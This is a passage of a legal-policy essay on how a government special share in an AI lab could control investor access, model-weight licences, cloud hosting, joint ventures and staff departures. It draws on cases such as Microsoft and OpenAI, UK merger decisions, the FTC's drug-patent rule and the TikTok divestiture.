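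British law treats de facto control as a higher level than material influence, and a majority stake as higher still. If an investor moves up a level, the CMA may be able to review the change as a new merger.

In March 2025 the CMA decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI when it first invested in 2019, which was too long ago to review. Microsoft had invested roughly $13 billion by the time of the decision, but the CMA found that its influence had not increased to de facto control. The CMA considered the whole relationship, including Microsoft's funding, its rights in OpenAI's models and OpenAI's need for its computing power, which had recently decreased. The decision was about jurisdiction, so it did not clear the partnership of harming competition.

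The CMA decided in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no voting rights, and the CMA did not think that Google's supply of computing power or its distribution of Anthropic's models gave it material influence over Anthropic's policy.

The Amazon and Anthropic decision, two months earlier, depended on size. Anthropic's British turnover was below £70 million, and the two companies did not have the combined 25 percent share of supply that the law then required. Amazon's influence therefore could not affect the result. Britain has since added a test aimed at large companies that buy smaller ones, so the CMA might be able to review a similar deal today.

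The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report on the same three partnerships, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), described the equity, revenue shares, and consultation, control and exclusivity rights that the cloud companies had received. The labs had also agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that the investors could get sensitive technical and business information that other companies could not, and that the labs might find it harder to switch suppliers. The staff did not conclude that any partnership broke the law.

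Material influence would be an awkward trigger for a special share. An investor might pass the threshold with its first deal and then gain further rights for years without reaching the next level, as Microsoft did. Deciding whether influence is material can also take a long time. The CMA's inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI, opened in December 2023, took 15 months. A lab about to sign a funding agreement needs to know whether to ask for consent, and a list of rights would make that easier to work out.

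### A veto over access

A lab's articles could turn the American access test into a requirement for consent. The lab would need the special shareholder's consent before it gave any of the following to someone who holds, or has agreed to acquire, its shares or convertible notes:

- Non-public technical information about how to train, run or secure its frontier models, or how to remove their safeguards.
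- A board seat, an observer's place or a right to nominate a director.
- A say, other than by voting shares, in how it develops, releases, licenses or protects those models.

This wording names the technology directly, so the veto would not change when the Commerce Department amended its export-control list. The veto would apply each time the lab granted a right, including to an existing investor. The wording also puts the duty on the lab, which has to follow its own articles. The drafter would need to exempt ordinary financial information, which investors need to value their shares. The drafter would also need to exempt employees doing their jobs, because many of a lab's researchers own its stock and the minister would otherwise have to approve their access to their own work.

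Suppose a lab worth $500 billion sells 4 percent of its shares to a foreign state fund for $20 billion and lets the fund send an observer to board meetings. The fund's stake is well below a 15 percent cap, and the fund has no power over the lab's decisions. The CMA would be unlikely to find material influence. Under the access veto, the lab would need consent because of the observer's seat, and the special shareholder would not have to prove that the observer had learned anything.

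The special shareholder might consent on condition that the observer leaves when the board discusses training methods or security, and does not receive board papers on those topics. Observers usually do not owe a company the legal duties that directors do, so the lab would also need a strong confidentiality agreement.

Different rights attached to the same 4 percent stake would give different results. In this table, the lab is a TID business only because of the personal data it holds:

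| Rights that come with the stake | CFIUS could review it? | Access veto applies? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary votes only | No | No |
| An observer's seat | Yes, as a covered investment | Yes |
| Monthly briefings on training methods | Probably not | Yes |
| Power to terminate the lab's significant contracts | Yes, as control | Only if the contracts concern how it develops, releases, licenses or protects its models |

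The last row shows that an access veto cannot replace a clause on change of control.

In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) questions how Anthropic's warnings about authoritarian governments fit with Abu Dhabi's part-ownership of the company. A special shareholder with a veto over access would want to know what rights came with that stake. An investor with only ordinary voting rights would not need the special shareholder's consent, even if the investor's owner were objectionable, unless the articles also limited who could hold shares.

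The veto could also cover domestic investors, whose investments CFIUS cannot review. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until July 2024, when it gave up the seat while competition authorities were examining the partnership. A government worried about one technology company getting access to several labs might want such seats to require its approval.

### Access without shares

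A company could avoid the veto by not buying any shares. The foreign fund might instead pay the lab $500 million a year for a "research partnership" that includes monthly technical briefings and places a few of the fund's engineers in the lab's offices. The fund would get more useful information than a board observer would, but the proposed wording would not require consent because the fund would not be an investor.

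Under the American rules, too, a covered investment must involve equity or a right to acquire it. A contract can still give a foreigner control, but only if it confers power over the company's important matters, and a right to receive briefings does not confer that power.

Congress considered a wider rule in an early version of FIRRMA, which would have covered some deals in which an American company supplied a foreign one with intellectual property and technical support, even if the foreign company bought no stake in the American one. Technology companies objected that CFIUS would end up reviewing routine business, and Congress left these transfers to export controls. That division made sense as long as the export-control list covered the technology that mattered. Now that 4E091 is gone, the list has no specific entry for model weights, although restrictions on sanctioned parties and some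 military users still apply.

The objection therefore holds for a veto that covers only investors. But investors are a good place to start, because a lab has relatively few funding rounds and its lawyers check the articles before each one. It may have thousands of commercial contracts, many involving some technical help, and if every one needed consent, the minister would have to approve even routine customer support.

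For people who own no shares, the veto could cover a shorter list, such as copies of the weights, the training code and detailed instruction in training a frontier model. The research partnership would then need consent, but a customer who only wants help connecting a chatbot to its website would not.

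## When does licensing a model amount to disposing of it?

A lab that licenses its model weights keeps the originals, so a veto over disposals may not apply. But some laws treat certain licences as transfers. Under American merger and tax rules, a licence usually has to be exclusive to count as one, a test that suits patents better than weights. Under a British security law, it is enough that someone has gained the use of an asset.

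### Types of licence

A licence is permission to use something that the owner could otherwise stop people from using. Lawyers classify licences by who else may use it:

- Under an exclusive licence, only the licensee may use the technology, and even the owner has to stop.
- Under a sole licence, the owner may go on using the technology but cannot license anyone else.
- Under a non-exclusive licence, the owner may license as many others as it likes.

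Companies often use "exclusive" more loosely. Microsoft had "exclusive" rights to OpenAI's technology for years while OpenAI sold ChatGPT to the public, so the arrangement was closer to a sole licence.

None of these terms describes what the licensee receives. Most of a lab's customers use the model through an interface, sending text to computers that run it and getting an answer back. They never hold the weights, and the lab can refuse a request or close an account. A licensee that receives the weights doesn't depend on the lab in this way. Its contract may forbid modifying them, but that only gives the lab grounds to sue and doesn't prevent further training.

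A non-exclusive licence that comes with the weights therefore transfers far more capability than an exclusive right to resell access through an interface.

### Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's models

Microsoft agreed in 2019 to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In return, it received exclusive rights to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to its technology, according to GeekWire, which examined more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's more guarded announcement that year, which described a plan to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its "preferred partner" for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems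 that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Microsoft also gained a veto similar to the one a special share gives. OpenAI needed approval for "Major Decisions", including a merger or a change of structure, from limited partners who had supplied most of the partnership's money, and Microsoft had supplied 85 percent. A Microsoft executive later testified that this veto covered OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, although Microsoft had no seat on the board.

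In September 2020 OpenAI licensed its GPT-3 model exclusively to Microsoft, while continuing to sell access to it through an API. Willison cites a press report that a 2023 agreement defined AGI financially, as systems able to earn OpenAI's early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion.

The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation. As Microsoft (2025) described it, Microsoft's rights remained exclusive until AGI, but an independent panel would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The agreement also split OpenAI's technology into two parts:

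- Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
- Microsoft kept its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, only through 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. Research included models that OpenAI meant only for internal use.

The agreement put model weights in the first group, along with the code for running models and for fine-tuning them (training them further for a particular purpose). Microsoft therefore kept the rights to the files and software it would need to run and adapt OpenAI's released models. It could also pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, but these were much higher than the computing power labs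 were then using for leading models.

In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that OpenAI's new funding and partners did not change the terms of their partnership, but the two companies changed those terms two months later. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032, according to Microsoft (2026), but it is now non-exclusive. Rival cloud providers can now host OpenAI's models, according to Quartz (2026).

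The April statement does not mention research methods or models built after AGI. Since it describes an amendment, the October terms on both may well still apply. An AGI declaration might therefore still end Microsoft's access to research methods, but not its licence to models, which the October agreement had already extended beyond AGI. Willison thinks the AGI clause no longer has any effect, because under the statement OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but that phrase covers only the payments.

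Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was 27 percent, but its *Form 10-K* (2026) puts it at about 25 percent for the year to June 2026. The smaller stake did not affect Microsoft's licence, but an official who watched only the share register would have seen the company's position weaken slightly.

### Would OpenAI have needed consent?

Suppose a government had held a special share in OpenAI since 2019, with a veto over disposals worth at least 25 percent of net assets, as at Rolls-Royce. The answers would depend on whether the articles counted licences as disposals:

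| Deal | What changed for Microsoft | Articles that do not mention licences | Articles that count licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Gained a commercial licence | Probably no consent needed | Consent quite possibly needed |
| 2020 | Gained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 | Doubtful | Depends on the price |
| October 2025 | Gained rights to later models, and more time | Probably no consent needed | Unclear, because the licence had no separate price |
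| April 2026 | Lost exclusivity but kept the licence | No consent needed | No consent needed |

If the articles do not mention licences, the GPT-3 licence is the best candidate for a disposal, because its exclusivity limited what OpenAI could do with its own model. But OpenAI kept the model and went on earning money from it, so a Delaware court that reads special rights narrowly would probably not call the licence a disposal.

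Counting licences as disposals would have helped in 2019 mainly because OpenAI was small. If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 percent of the partners' money, the other partners had put in about $176 million. If OpenAI's net assets before the deal were also about $176 million, the threshold would have been $44 million, and the licence would have needed consent if it accounted for even 4.4 percent of what Microsoft paid. However, the $1 billion also bought a share of future profits, and the companies did not need to price the licence separately.

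The October 2025 agreement would have been harder to value. OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to models built after AGI, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so the largest sum in the deal was owed by the licensor to the licensee. An auditor would have had little basis for working out what Microsoft paid for the licence.

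Timing would also have weakened the veto. In 2019 OpenAI was offering to license technology it had not yet built, and its best language model, GPT-2, could write a few passable paragraphs. A minister who approved the licence then could not have vetoed the transfer of much more capable models later under the same agreement. The current licence raises the same problem because it covers models that OpenAI will build in 2031.

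The articles could require fresh consent before a lab delivers the weights of each new model generation. Licensees would object, with some reason, that they were paying for models a minister might withhold. A minister could instead approve a licence for a few years or for named models, and the companies could later apply to extend it.

### The American rule on drug patents

American companies have to notify the government before large mergers and acquisitions, including purchases of assets. An exclusive patent licence can count as an asset purchase. To decide whether it did, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used to ask whether the licensee had received the exclusive rights to "make, use and sell" the product. According to Managing IP's *FTC changes premerger notification rules for drug patents*, the FTC found that some drug companies avoided reporting by transferring most of these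 rights but not all. For example, a company might keep the right to manufacture the drug and supply it to the licensee.

The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (2013) introduced a broader test for the pharmaceutical industry, now in 16 CFR 801.2(g). A licence counts as an acquisition if it transfers "all commercially significant rights". The definition, quoted in Crowell & Moring's *FTC Finalizes New HSR Rules for Transfer of Pharmaceutical Industry Patent Rights*, requires that only the licensee may use the patent in a particular therapeutic area, or for a specific condition within it. The licence still counts if the owner keeps the right to make the drug for the licensee, or to help develop and market it.

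Suppose a company owns a patent on a compound that might treat both arthritis and cancer. It gives another company the exclusive right to use the compound for arthritis, but keeps the cancer rights and continues to make the pills. Under the old test, the companies could argue that they had nothing to report because the owner still made the pills. Under the new test, the licence is an acquisition, which they have to report if it is large enough.

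The industry's trade association, PhRMA, sued, arguing that Congress had not authorised the FTC to write a notification rule for a single industry. A federal court upheld the rule in 2014, and JD Supra reports that the appeals court in Washington affirmed the decision. The FTC had explained that it saw this kind of licence mainly in the drug industry, and the judges found that reason sufficient.

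A special share could usefully borrow the rule that a licence can still count as a disposal when the owner keeps a minor right. Otherwise a lab could avoid the restriction by licensing every important right and keeping, say, the right to use the model for weather forecasting. But the rule does not cover non-exclusive licences, which, as Mondaq explains, companies do not have to report even when the owner keeps very little.

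### The tax test of "all substantial rights"

US tax law also has to distinguish a sale from a licence, because it can tax the profit on a sale at a lower rate than royalties. Under section 1235 of the tax code, an inventor who transfers "all substantial rights" to a patent has sold it, even if the parties call the contract a licence and the buyer pays in instalments that depend on its sales.

Under the Treasury's regulations, a patent transfer qualifies as a sale only if the inventor keeps no valuable rights in the patent. A transfer does not qualify if it covers only part of the country, ends before the patent does, or leaves out a valuable field of use. The arthritis licence would fail because the inventor kept the cancer rights. The same licence can therefore be an acquisition under merger law but not a sale under tax law.

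Microsoft's licence would not have counted as a disposal under the tax test at any stage, because OpenAI always kept the right to use its own models, which was its most valuable right.

A court can also reach a different answer within the same tax code when a rule has a different purpose. In 1973 the US Court of Claims considered a non-exclusive patent licence that the chemical company DuPont had given its French subsidiary in exchange for shares. The tax authorities argued that DuPont had not transferred property because it had kept substantial rights. The court disagreed, because the rule was meant to let companies reorganise their assets without paying tax at once, and a non-exclusive licence was a valuable asset. A drafter who writes only "transfer" in a special share similarly leaves a judge to work out the purpose of the restriction.

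### Ten licences instead of one

A government with a special share over a lab is concerned with how many outsiders can run the model and who they are. Exclusivity is a sensible test for competition and tax, where the concerns are different. A competition authority worries about losing a competitor, and a non-exclusive licence usually adds one. A tax authority wants to know whether the seller still has the asset.

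Suppose a lab can grant one company an exclusive licence for $20 billion, or ten companies non-exclusive licences for $2 billion each, and every licensee receives the weights. The American tests might count the exclusive licence as a transfer, but they would not count any of the non-exclusive ones. Yet the non-exclusive licences would give copies to ten outside organisations, each with its own staff, security and owners. If each organisation had an independent 3 percent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 26 percent.

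A lab that publishes its weights under an open licence goes further, because it gives a non-exclusive licence to anyone who wants one. A test based on exclusivity would not cover such a release, however capable the model. The October 2025 agreement allows OpenAI to release models this way if they meet certain capability criteria.

A government might still want a separate veto over exclusive licences, because they can restrict its own access. In October 2025, Microsoft said that OpenAI could sell API access to American national-security customers on any company's cloud. Before that, Microsoft's exclusive rights had apparently limited which cloud those customers could use.

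### Section 9 of the National Security and Investment Act

British law comes much closer to what a special share over a lab would need. Under section 9 of the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that lets them use it, use it more than before, or direct how it is used. The Act covers information and techniques with economic value, and gives source code, algorithms and software as examples, so it almost certainly covers model weights. A licence can count even if it is not exclusive, and there is no minimum price.

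The first deal that ministers blocked under the Act was a licence. The University of Manchester had developed two vision sensors, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, which process images on the camera chip and can help a robot or drone react quickly. It planned to license the technology to a Chinese company, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology, which could have developed, made and sold products based on it. In July 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, prohibited the deal because the technology had potential military as well as civilian uses. The university would have kept its sensors and its ownership of the technology, so a clause on disposing of assets would probably not have applied.

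A clause modelled on section 9 would have covered Microsoft's 2019 and 2020 licences. It would also have covered the October 2025 agreement, because rights to later models let Microsoft use more of OpenAI's technology than before. It would not have covered the April 2026 amendment, which gave Microsoft no new rights of use.

Section 9 may cover too much. A law firm that subscribes to a chatbot arguably acquires a right to use the model, and the Act exempts most consumer purchases but not business purchases. This breadth causes little trouble in practice because nobody has to notify the government of an asset deal, and ministers choose which ones to examine. But under a special share, the company usually needs consent before it acts. If a lab's articles copied section 9 word for word, the lab might need the minister's consent for every business subscription.

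A lab's articles could avoid this by requiring consent only when someone becomes able to run or modify the model outside the lab's control. The law firm could subscribe freely, but a company that wanted a copy of the weights would need consent, whatever the type or price of the licence. If the company also planned to hire the lab's researchers, the minister would have more reason to refuse.

### Rights that depend on a later event

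A lab can also promise to hand over its weights only if something goes wrong. A bank that has built its fraud checks around a lab's model might ask for an escrow arrangement, in which a neutral agent holds a copy of the weights and releases it if the lab becomes insolvent. Software customers have long made such arrangements for source code. The bank might also want a step-in right, which would let it take over the service if the lab could no longer provide it. A lender might take a security interest in the weights, so that it could sell them if the lab failed to repay a loan.

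The British Act generally disregards rights of this kind until the event happens, unless the holder can cause it. Ministers can wait because they have statutory powers over whoever ends up with the asset. A special shareholder is in a much weaker position once the event happens, because the articles bind the lab and its shareholders but not an escrow agent or a bank. If the lab is insolvent, an English administrator or an American bankruptcy trustee can generally sell its assets without asking the shareholders. American bankruptcy law also lets a licensee keep using technology it has already licensed, and enforce a related escrow agreement, even if the trustee rejects the contract.

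Suppose a lab takes out a loan and gives the lenders security over everything it owns, including its weights. It later defaults, and the lenders sell the weights to a foreign company. An ordinary disposal clause might never apply, because the lab sold nothing when it signed the loan and the lenders made the later sale.

The articles would therefore have to require consent when the lab first grants such a right. The special shareholder could consent on condition that the lenders contract with the government to sell the weights only to a buyer it approves. Lenders would probably charge more for the loan, because having fewer possible buyers would lower the price they could get for the weights. The lab could also leave the weights out of the security and offer its chips and data centres, which a bank can value more easily. The loan documents would then have to exclude the weights expressly,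 since standard ones often cover all of a borrower's assets without listing them.

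## Can cloud hosting or a joint venture hand over a model without a sale?

A cloud company may have a lab's weights on its machines every day, whereas a customer with an escrow arrangement gets them only if something goes wrong. The lab pays the cloud company for the service, so there is no sale price to test against a disposal clause. A lab can also give another company the weights through a joint venture, usually in return for shares in the venture. Neither cloud hosting nor a joint venture changes who owns the lab or its model.

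### What a cloud company holds

The cloud company usually owns the servers and chips, while the lab keeps its legal rights in the model. A hosting contract normally gives the host no permission to use the weights for itself. Ordinary hosting therefore probably falls outside section 9 of the British National Security and Investment Act, which depends on a right to use the asset. But the host may still be able to copy the weights.

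The lab can encrypt the stored files and keep the keys, so a thief who takes a disk gets nothing useful. A running model is harder to protect because the chips need the decrypted weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that, without special protection, the weights are unencrypted in the machine's memory and on the connections between its chips. The host's operating system or someone with physical access can read them there, even if the lab keeps the keys.

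Copying a two-terabyte model over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take under three minutes. If the lab limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take about 18 days, and a security team might notice it. The limit works against a hacker or a dishonest employee, but a host that runs the network can lift it.

Labs sell their models through the large clouds, but the arrangements differ in who runs the model. Anthropic's Claude models are available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft has let rival clouds offer its models since April 2026. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says Amazon deploys each provider's models in a dedicated account that the provider cannot access. This keeps customers' data away from the labs, but it also means Amazon runs a working copy outside the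 lab's reach. By contrast, when Microsoft began selling Claude through its Foundry service in November 2025, the models ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Microsoft handled access and billing.

| Arrangement | Does the cloud company have a usable copy? |
|---|---|
| It resells access and passes requests to machines the lab controls | No |
| It runs the model itself, in accounts it administers | Yes |
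| The lab runs the model on rented machines without special protection | It could probably make one |
| The lab runs the model on rented machines with confidential computing | Probably not, unless it defeats the hardware |

### Data centres abroad

The location of the machines matters because the local government can give orders to whoever operates them. A contract under English or Delaware law might let the lab sue the operator afterwards, but it would not stop local police from entering the building. An American cloud company with a data centre abroad may have to obey orders from two governments, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that a provider controls, wherever it is stored.

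In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster of AI computers in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati technology company, would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Running a model on that cluster requires storing its weights there. OpenAI could instead serve Emirati customers from the United States without sending any weights abroad, though replies would be slightly slower.

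A special share with the usual triggers would not cover the move to Abu Dhabi, because no shares change hands and the lab does not dispose of any assets. A drafter could require government consent before the lab first sends weights to a new country. That rule would be easier to apply than a test of how much control the foreign host has.

### What confidential computing adds

Confidential computing uses features of the processor to protect a running program from the owner of the machine. Typically, the lab uploads its encrypted weights, and the hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software it is running. The lab's server checks the attestation and releases the decryption key only if the software is what the lab expects. In principle, the host can then run the model without being able to read the weights.

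Slower performance used to deter companies from using confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance* reports changes to software and settings that let protected models run almost as fast as unprotected ones, so a minister could reasonably ask for this protection as a condition of consent.

Technical papers differ on how complete the protection is. The benchmarking paper describes the weights as encrypted even in the graphics chip's memory. *CloakLM* (2026), which covers the same generation of Nvidia hardware, describes them as unencrypted there but protected by controls on which programs may read them. The difference matters most when the host can take the machine apart, and a cloud company has unlimited time alone with its servers. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000, attached to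 a server's memory, to extract the secret keys that make attestations trustworthy.

The lab must also trust other companies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that chip makers and cloud operators provide these services jointly. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, running the model in a protected area is not enough, and the lab also has to protect the weights while it loads them and while many machines share the work.

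The last section suggested requiring consent when someone becomes able to run or modify a model outside the lab's control. For hosting, "able" needs a more careful definition. If it means technically able, the lab might need consent for nearly every data centre it rents, but if it means legally permitted, almost no hosting contract would need it. It would be more practical for the special shareholder to approve hosts than individual contracts. The lab could then add machines freely at an approved cloud company, as long as it used confidential computing, kept the encryption keys and stayed within the agreed countries. If the cloud company ran the model itself, the lab would need separate consent, because the host would have a usable copy from the start.

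### Joint ventures and the evenly split company

A joint venture is a business that two or more companies own together. A lab might contribute a licence and a copy of its weights, while a partner contributes cash, chips or local customers. OpenAI and the Japanese group SoftBank each own half of a venture that sells AI services to companies in Japan. A sales venture can use OpenAI's interface without holding the weights, but one that ran the model on its own machines would need a copy.

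Under Article 18(e) of the Rolls-Royce articles, diluting a subsidiary can be a material disposal only if Rolls-Royce loses control of that subsidiary. Suppose a lab's articles have the same wording. The lab puts a copy of its weights into a wholly owned subsidiary, as the exemption for transfers within the group allows. The subsidiary then issues new shares to a partner until the lab and the partner each have half the votes and half the directors.

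The articles treat the lab as having lost control if the subsidiary becomes a "subsidiary undertaking" of someone else. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, that happens if the partner has most of the votes, can appoint most of the board, or has the power to exercise dominant influence. A partner with exactly half the votes and board seats fails the first two tests and, in a balanced venture, probably the third. Yet the lab can no longer pass a resolution if the partner objects, so in ordinary language it has lost control.

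The outcome depends on whether the deeming rule describes the only way to lose control. It probably doesn't, because Article 18 counts assets as material "if (and only if)" they meet its financial tests, while the rule on control uses a plain "if". The lab could reply that nobody would write such a detailed rule if the ordinary meaning of control already applied. That argument is probably weaker, but it is plausible enough for a lab to rely on if it wanted to avoid asking the minister.

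| Split of the venture | Has the lab lost control? |
|---|---|
| Lab 51 percent, partner 49 percent | No |
| Half each, with no casting vote | Unclear |
| Half each, and the partner's chairman has a casting vote on the board | Probably |
| Lab 49 percent, partner 51 percent | Yes |

If the lab keeps control of the joint venture, the venture still belongs to the lab's group, so the lab could send it each new model without the government's consent, even though an outsider owns half of the venture.

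Even if the minister won the argument about control, the deal might be too small under the financial tests for the veto to apply. Suppose the subsidiary has only $1 billion of net assets, because the weights have no book value, and the partner pays $10 billion for its half. Both figures are below the $15 billion at which a lab with $60 billion of net assets would need consent.

The lab could also avoid Article 18(e) by setting up a new company with the partner at the outset. The new company would never have been the lab's subsidiary, so the lab would have no stake to reduce, and only the licence could need consent. For model weights, the articles should treat any company the lab does not wholly own as an outsider. The lab would then need consent to deliver the weights to the venture, whether it owned 49, 50 or 51 percent of it.

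### Boeing and Embraer

Embraer's deal with Boeing would have given Boeing most of Embraer's commercial business without changing who owned Embraer. Boeing was to pay $4.2 billion for 80 percent of a new company that would make the commercial jets, and Embraer would keep 20 percent. A second venture, owned 51 percent by Embraer and 49 percent by Boeing, would sell Embraer's KC-390 military transport aircraft.

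According to a memorandum reported by Bloomberg in 2018, Boeing would have "full strategic and operational control and management" of the jet company. Embraer would have one non-voting board member and could block ten matters, including moving the existing operations out of Brazil and changing the company's purpose. None of the ten dealt with who could use the technology, and the two companies had agreed to license intellectual property to each other. The blocking rights belonged to Embraer, so the Brazilian government would have had to rely on Embraer to use them.

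Embraer would also have had an option to sell Boeing any part of its remaining stake at the original price. A minister who approved an 80 percent sale on those terms would in effect also have approved a possible sale of the other 20 percent. Consent to a joint venture should therefore specify whether it covers later changes in the partners' stakes, including those that an existing option allows.

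Brazil's golden share in Embraer covered the transfer of a controlling interest in the company, but this deal was for the sale of a division. The companies still made it conditional on the government's approval. On 10 January 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro's government decided not to use its veto and said that the terms observed "national sovereignty and interests", according to the news agency ANBA. No court had to decide whether the veto applied. If the government had objected and Embraer had gone ahead, the government would have had to show that another item on its list of matters subject to veto covered the sale. A manufacturer that depends on military orders has good reason to ask permission whether or not the clause requires it, so Brazil's influence over the deal is weak evidence that the clause was wide enough.

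The deal collapsed for other reasons when Boeing withdrew in April 2020, saying that Embraer had not met the conditions in time. Embraer accused Boeing of inventing excuses to avoid paying, and in 2024 Boeing agreed to pay $150 million to end the dispute. Because the sale had never closed, Embraer still had its factories and designs and could reabsorb the division it had spent months separating. A lab that had given a partner its weights early, perhaps for testing by engineers, could not be sure of getting every copy back. The articles should therefore prohibit any delivery before the special shareholder consents.

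### TikTok's American venture

The TikTok case began with a law that tried to cover both ownership and technology. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of 2024, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, required ByteDance to give up TikTok's American business or see it banned. Under the Act, a company is under a foreign adversary's control if it meets any of these tests:

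- It is based in, or organised under the laws of, an adversary country such as China.
- People or companies based there own at least 20 percent of it, directly or indirectly.
- It is subject to their direction or control.

A sale also had to rule out any "operational relationship" between TikTok's American business and ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos to users. The president decides whether a sale meets these conditions.

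ByteDance kept 19.9 percent of the joint venture that took over in January 2026. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* lists three managing investors with 15 percent each: the American investment firm Silver Lake, Oracle, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that also owns stakes in several AI labs. Affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold nearly a third, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Those investors have a financial interest in ByteDance's success, but their shares count towards the 20 percent threshold only if they are based in an adversary country.

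The margin is thin. If the venture bought back and cancelled half a percent of its shares, all from other investors, ByteDance's stake would rise to exactly 20 percent without ByteDance buying any shares. A drafter who uses a percentage threshold should require the company to recheck shareholders' stakes after every share issue and buyback.

A stake below 20 percent also doesn't settle whether a foreign adversary directs or controls a company. In the executive order *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, Trump (2025) explained that no adversary would control the venture "since" ByteDance and its affiliates would own less than 20 percent, among other reasons such as American majority ownership and a new board. But the Act lists its three tests as alternatives, so a company can fail the third, direction or control, even with no foreign shareholders. Ownership caps in a special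 share carry the same risk, because officials who see a stake just under the limit may stop looking for other forms of control.

### The licensed algorithm

ByteDance still owns the intellectual property in TikTok's algorithm and licenses a copy to the American joint venture, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service analysis. The venture retrains the algorithm on American users' data and keeps it in Oracle's cloud. Oracle also reviews the source code, although it owns 15 percent of the venture. ByteDance still runs TikTok's advertising and e-commerce in the United States.

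The president found that these arrangements ruled out an operational relationship, but others think the licence is one. In September 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said that the law barred cooperation on the algorithm, according to PBS. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, called the licence the "exact type of ongoing relationship" Congress had sought to prohibit in a letter to the venture. Markey (2026) also asked whether ByteDance had handed over the code once or would keep supplying and overseeing it. In *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), investors in TikTok's competitors allege that the two companies still have a deep operational relationship, and seek to add a former TikTok employee as a witness and fellow petitioner.

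Markey's question matters because the venture could manage without ByteDance if it had a complete copy and the skill to maintain it, but not if it needed regular updates. Markey gives the example of an urgent security patch with a malicious change hidden in it. The venture would have to install the patch at once or leave users exposed while it checked the code. A Justice Department official had earlier cited an Oracle estimate that reviewing all of TikTok's code would take three years. The public still knows little about the terms. TikTok withdrew in September from a public session on the algorithm, according to the Select Committee on China's *TikTok Breaks Commitment to Publicly Answer Questions* (2026).

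A government protecting a lab faces the opposite danger, the one China faced here. ByteDance's algorithm was valuable Chinese technology, and a company with mostly American owners was getting a copy. A veto over disposals might not have covered the licence, because ByteDance kept the original. China had instead added recommendation algorithms to its export-control list in 2020, which gave it a say over the technology itself.

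The 2024 Act explicitly prohibits "any cooperation" in operating the algorithm, but the licence went ahead because the president had the power to decide that it complied. A special share has the same limit, because a minister who wants a deal can consent to it. The articles could at least require the lab to give the minister the full licence, including any promise of updates, before the minister decides.

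Vague wording gives a willing government even more room. An older law bans TikTok from federal devices if ByteDance, or a company "owned by" ByteDance, develops or provides it. In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that the ban no longer applied. It interpreted "owned" as meaning a controlling stake, partly because people call Mark Zuckerberg the owner of Meta but would not say the same of an ordinary shareholder. The budget office lifted the ban the next month and notified federal agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026). If Congress had defined ownership as any stake above, say, 5 percent, the lawyers could not have reached that conclusion.

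The opinion also concluded that ByteDance had not "developed" the new version, because the venture was retraining the algorithm. A lab's partner could use the same argument. Suppose the special shareholder lets a joint venture have a model's weights on condition that it does not pass the lab's model to anyone else. The venture could then train the weights for a few more weeks, rename the result and license it to a foreign company as its own work. To prevent this, the condition would have to cover every model the venture makes from the lab's weights, however much it has changed them.

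## What can a veto do when the staff leave and the company stays?

A special shareholder cannot stop a lab's researchers from resigning and using what they know at another company, even if the share places conditions on the weights they trained. This is because the articles bind the company and its shareholders but not its employees. However, technology companies that have hired teams from AI start-ups have generally also wanted something from the start-up itself, such as a licence or a promise not to sue, and the articles can require the special shareholder's consent before the company grants it.

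### Skill that is hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have not written down and perhaps cannot. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes this definition from the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which can be stored in a document or computer file. Model weights and code are explicit, but the ability to tell from a few early readings that a training run is going wrong may be tacit.

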